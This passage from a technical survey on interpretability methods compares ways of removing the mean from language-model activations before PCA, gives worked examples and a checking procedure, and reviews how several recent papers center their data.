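Let û = μ/m be the unit vector along the mean. The methods change a row x as follows:

- Subtraction: x − μ
- Projection: x − (x · û)û
- Dropping: x − (x · v₁)v₁

Subtracting the mean removes the same vector from every row, so the mean becomes zero and the covariance is still S. Projecting out the mean direction û also brings the mean to zero, but it removes each row's entire component along û, so it deletes any feature variance in that direction. Dropping v₁ deletes all the variance along v₁, and it leaves part of the mean behind unless v₁ points exactly along the mean.

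The table shows each method applied to the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 4 and 1, the mean at 45 degrees and m² = 9.

| | Length of remaining mean | Remaining variance | Cosine of the new leading direction with centered PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Projection | 0 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Dropping | 0.48 | 2.03 | 0.58 |

As the mean gets longer, v₁ moves toward û, so dropping v₁ becomes equivalent to projecting out û rather than to subtracting the mean. At m² = 100, the cosine in the last column is still only 0.70. A shorter mean makes the result worse, because at m² = 1, v₁ is mostly centered PC1, and dropping it leaves a direction whose cosine with centered PC1 is 0.16.

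All three methods agree exactly if v₁ is the mean direction and the tokens don't vary along it. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) says that v₁ only has to be collinear with the mean for centered component k to equal uncentered component k+1. This is wrong when the tokens vary a lot along the mean. If the mean in the example lies along the first axis, so do v₁ and centered PC1, and dropping v₁ leaves only the second axis.

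Projection is most harmful when the mean consists largely of a feature. If one common feature produces the whole mean, subtraction keeps the feature's variance, while projection deletes the feature. But projection can be useful if the offset's size varies from token to token and the researcher doesn't care about that variation. If the offset's length averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, subtraction leaves a variance of 1 along û and projection leaves none.

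"All-but-the-top" removes dominant directions by subtracting the mean and then projecting out the top principal components, so it deletes variance that centering keeps. Some papers treat the two methods as similar. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) centers a language model's output embeddings and calls this analogous to all-but-the-top.

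When the rows are differences between paired activations, the mean may be the signal. For one Llama model, *HeadEdit* (2026) therefore keeps the mean as one of its eight directions and uses centered PCA to find the other seven.

The order of centering and normalization also matters. *Measuring Affinity* compared the embeddings' dot products with a bias vector before and after scaling each embedding to unit length. The two sets of dot products were nearly uncorrelated without centering, but strongly correlated when the embeddings were centered before scaling. Scaling can also create a new mean. The centered rows (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) from the three-token example average zero, but after scaling to unit length they average (0.10, 0.10). Rows normalized after centering therefore need to be centered again before the SVD.

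Subtracting the mean removes only a constant. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that centering made representations more similar for every pair of models tested, but cautions that other model-specific biases may remain.

### Which mean to subtract

The rows that go into the average determine what centering removes. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

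h = μ + posₜ + ctx_c + residual.

Here μ is the pooled mean over all tokens, posₜ is the average at position t minus μ, and ctx_c is the average over text c minus μ. Subtracting the pooled mean removes only μ, while subtracting a separate mean at each position also removes posₜ.

Centering by position, which subtracts a separate mean at each token position, can eliminate an extreme first token. If the first token has the same vector in every text, the mean for that position equals the vector, and subtracting it leaves zero. Pooled centering removed only 1/128 of the long row's squared length in the example of one long row among 128. Centering by position doesn't work for extreme tokens whose positions vary. It also deletes features tied to position, which is a problem for prompts built from a template, where the same word may always come fifth.

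*Compressing Large Language Models with PCA Without Performance Loss* (2025) fits a separate PCA at each position. Each position then has its own directions, so scores on the first component aren't comparable across positions.

**Datasets.** Subtracting one dataset's mean from another dataset leaves an offset equal to the difference between their means. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) encountered this offset when studying three types of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. It trained a classifier on activations from prompts that assigned the model a persona, then tested it on scenarios without one. At layer 22, accuracy was 45% when the classifier was applied directly and 82% when each dataset was standardized with its own mean and standard deviation, compared with 33% for chance. Standardizing also rescales every coordinate, so removing the offset may not explain the whole gain.

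**Classes.** Giving each dataset its own mean works best when the datasets contain the same mix of classes. Suppose a fraction q of the rows belongs to class A and the rest to class B. The pooled mean is qμ_A + (1 − q)μ_B, and after subtracting it the class means are

(1 − q)(μ_A − μ_B) for A and −q(μ_A − μ_B) for B.

Subtracting the mean puts zero halfway between the means of two balanced classes, A and B. If 90% of the rows belong to A, zero is a tenth of the way from A's mean to B's. The distance between the class means is the same, so a newly trained classifier would do just as well. But a classifier that learned its threshold on balanced data could mislabel many members of A.

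Subtracting each class's own mean sets both class means to zero, which removes the difference between them. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) attributes the detectability of hallucinations to that difference, so this subtraction would remove the signal. The direction of the difference also depended on the dataset, with an average absolute cosine between datasets of only 0.10–0.13 in the three models tested.

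Centering by class is useful when differences between classes are irrelevant to the question. In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) recorded a speech model's activations for eight sentences in 80 requested styles, then subtracted each sentence's mean to isolate speaking style. Only 590 of the 640 combinations passed their checks, so the sentences had slightly different sets of styles. If an activation is the sum of a sentence effect and a style effect, the subtraction leaves the style effect minus the average effect of the styles kept for that sentence. That average differs between sentences, so some sentence-specific information remains. Fitting the sentence and style effects together by least squares would avoid this.

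The choice of mean may matter less when the data are balanced. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used math problems translated into eleven languages to look for language directions. One method averaged the activations for each language and removed what the averages shared. The other subtracted the mean over each problem's translations, scaled the results to unit length and centered them again before PCA. At the layers compared in four models, ten directions from the second method captured only 1.4 to 6.7 percentage points more of the change caused by translation than the first method did.

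### A checking procedure

The following steps test what a leading direction reflects:

1. Compute the mean vector, v₁ and the absolute cosine between them. Then compute the mean fraction, which is the squared average of the scores on v₁ divided by the average of their squares.
2. Subtract the pooled mean, run the SVD again and compare centered PC1 with v₁.
3. Leave out first positions and special tokens, recompute the mean and repeat steps 1 and 2. If a few of the remaining vectors are still far longer than the rest, leave those out as well.
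4. Fit the mean and the directions on half of the documents and check whether the other half gives the same results.
5. Test any proposed feature against labels or by intervening on the model.

*Learning to Read Out* applied the first two steps to output weights. The cosine between the mean row and v₁ was close to 1, and centering the rows reduced the ratio of the first singular value to the second. The paper used a separate mean for each training checkpoint so that growth in the mean wouldn't look like a change in the features.

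Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position ended PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, so Step 3 includes vector length. Steps 1 and 2 need repeating because an extreme token can hide an offset that becomes the leading direction only after the token is removed.

In step 4, all the tokens from one document should go into the same half, since they share a topic and style. Punglia and colleagues likewise kept all translations of a problem together. Agreement between the halves rules out sampling noise, but it doesn't show that the direction is a feature, because directions produced by offsets and extreme tokens can also be very stable. If centered PC1 differs between the halves, the top two variances may be nearly equal. In that case, the plane spanned by the first two components may be stable even though neither direction is.

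The table shows how to interpret the results of the first three steps.

| Cosine of v₁ with the mean | Mean fraction of v₁ | After centering | Without extreme tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Another direction usually leads | v₁ barely changes | Shared offset |
| Any | Near 0 | PC1 is close to v₁ | v₁ changes and its share falls sharply | Extreme tokens |
| Any | Near 0 | PC1 is close to v₁ | v₁ barely changes | Varying feature, if step 5 supports it |
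| Any | In between | Substantial variance remains along v₁ | v₁ barely changes | Undecided |

If the halves in step 4 give different results, the question is undecided regardless of the table. The table has no exact cutoffs because the acceptable error depends on what the result is used for. Even with a mean fraction of 0.9, a tenth of the sum of squared scores comes from differences between tokens.

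In the top row, centered PC1 may still point along v₁, which means that the tokens share an offset and also vary most along the same line. In that case, the centered scores are the ones to interpret. In the second row, a rare but very strong feature would give the same results as extreme tokens. Checking which tokens were left out can help distinguish the two. If they are mostly start tokens and punctuation, massive activations are the more likely explanation.

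When it is unclear whether v₁ is the mean or a feature, as in the 45-degree example with m² = 9, the best option is usually to set v₁ aside and take centered PC1 to step 5.

Step 5 needs a control that removes other high-variance directions, as well as one that removes random directions. Punglia and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language of an activation, then removed ten directions without retraining the classifiers. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 100% to 36% whether they removed directions found from language averages or the top ten principal components, which were found without language labels. Removing ten random directions had no effect. A comparison with random directions alone would have suggested that the damage was specific to the language directions, when removing any high-variance directions may do similar damage.

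Classifiers retrained after each removal were always at least 99.7% accurate, so the removed directions didn't contain all of the model's information about language.

An intervention can improve one measure while harming another. Editing language directions in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on math problems from 62.8% to 65.8% in the best case, but the model answered in the wrong language more often, so the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. A milder edit raised that share to 64.2%, but Punglia and colleagues chose it from 37 configurations using the same benchmark, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new data.

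### Current practice

Several 2026 papers specify which mean they subtract. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations over each role's responses. They subtracted the mean of these role vectors before PCA, which removed any offset the roles shared. Characters such as ghosts and bards were at one end of PC1, and roles such as evaluator and consultant were at the other.

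Lu and colleagues then checked PC1 against a direction they computed without PCA, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. The cosine between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. A shared offset can't explain this agreement, because it cancels in the difference. Steering away from the Assistant end of PC1 also made the models more likely to take on other personas. For other models, they recommend the difference vector, since PC1 may not be the same axis.

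Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, subtracted each layer's mean activation over sentences in two languages. The sentences came in translated pairs, so the languages were equally represented and the mean was halfway between them. He then chose, from the top 150 components, the one that best separated the languages, rather than assuming that the leading component represented language. He measured separation as the difference between the languages' average scores relative to the spread within each language.

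The same study used mean ablation on the language direction d:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d)d,

In one steering test on Qwen 3.5-2B, moving activations toward Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a move of the same size in a random direction. The results of Punglia and colleagues suggest that a high-variance direction unrelated to language would be a stricter control than a random one.

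An offset can remain even when a paper reports a centering step. In *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He subtracted the mean across 4,803 gene positions, but only 2,039 of them had nonzero vectors, and the rest were unused slots.

The formula for combining two datasets shows why this matters. If a fraction q of the rows is in use and the rest are zero, the covariance is

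S = qS_used + q(1 − q)μ_used μ_usedᵀ.

With q = 0.42, the offset of the used rows still contributes 58% of its squared length, relative to the covariance of those rows. So the leading direction, which held 93.4% of the variance at the last layer, may partly separate used slots from unused ones.

The leading direction's share was still 77% among 195 named genes, all of them in use. But the paper doesn't specify whether Kendiukhov centered this smaller matrix on its own mean. If he used the full matrix's mean, much of the offset would remain in the smaller matrix too.

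Kendiukhov interprets the direction as a map of where proteins are located in the cell. In support of this, only 0.4% of random reassignments of the gene labels separated secreted proteins as strongly as the real labels did. This links the scores to biology, but it doesn't show that location accounts for most of the variance. Repeating the SVD on the 2,039 nonzero rows, centered on their own mean, would better test how dominant the direction is.

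*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) doesn't specify whether the activation matrices were centered before the SVD. The paper measures how an image model's activations change when the image is rotated or shifted, and it keeps enough components of each matrix to explain 99% of the "cumulative variance". If the matrices weren't centered, the mean counts toward the 99%, and a large enough mean could reach the threshold with a single component. The main trends were similar for thresholds from 95% to 99.5%, so the results don't seem to depend much on the exact number of components.

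Definitions of PCA also vary in whether they mention centering. Barez and colleagues define it for a mean-centered activation matrix, while a passage on interpretability in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) describes it as an SVD of residual-stream activations and doesn't mention centering.
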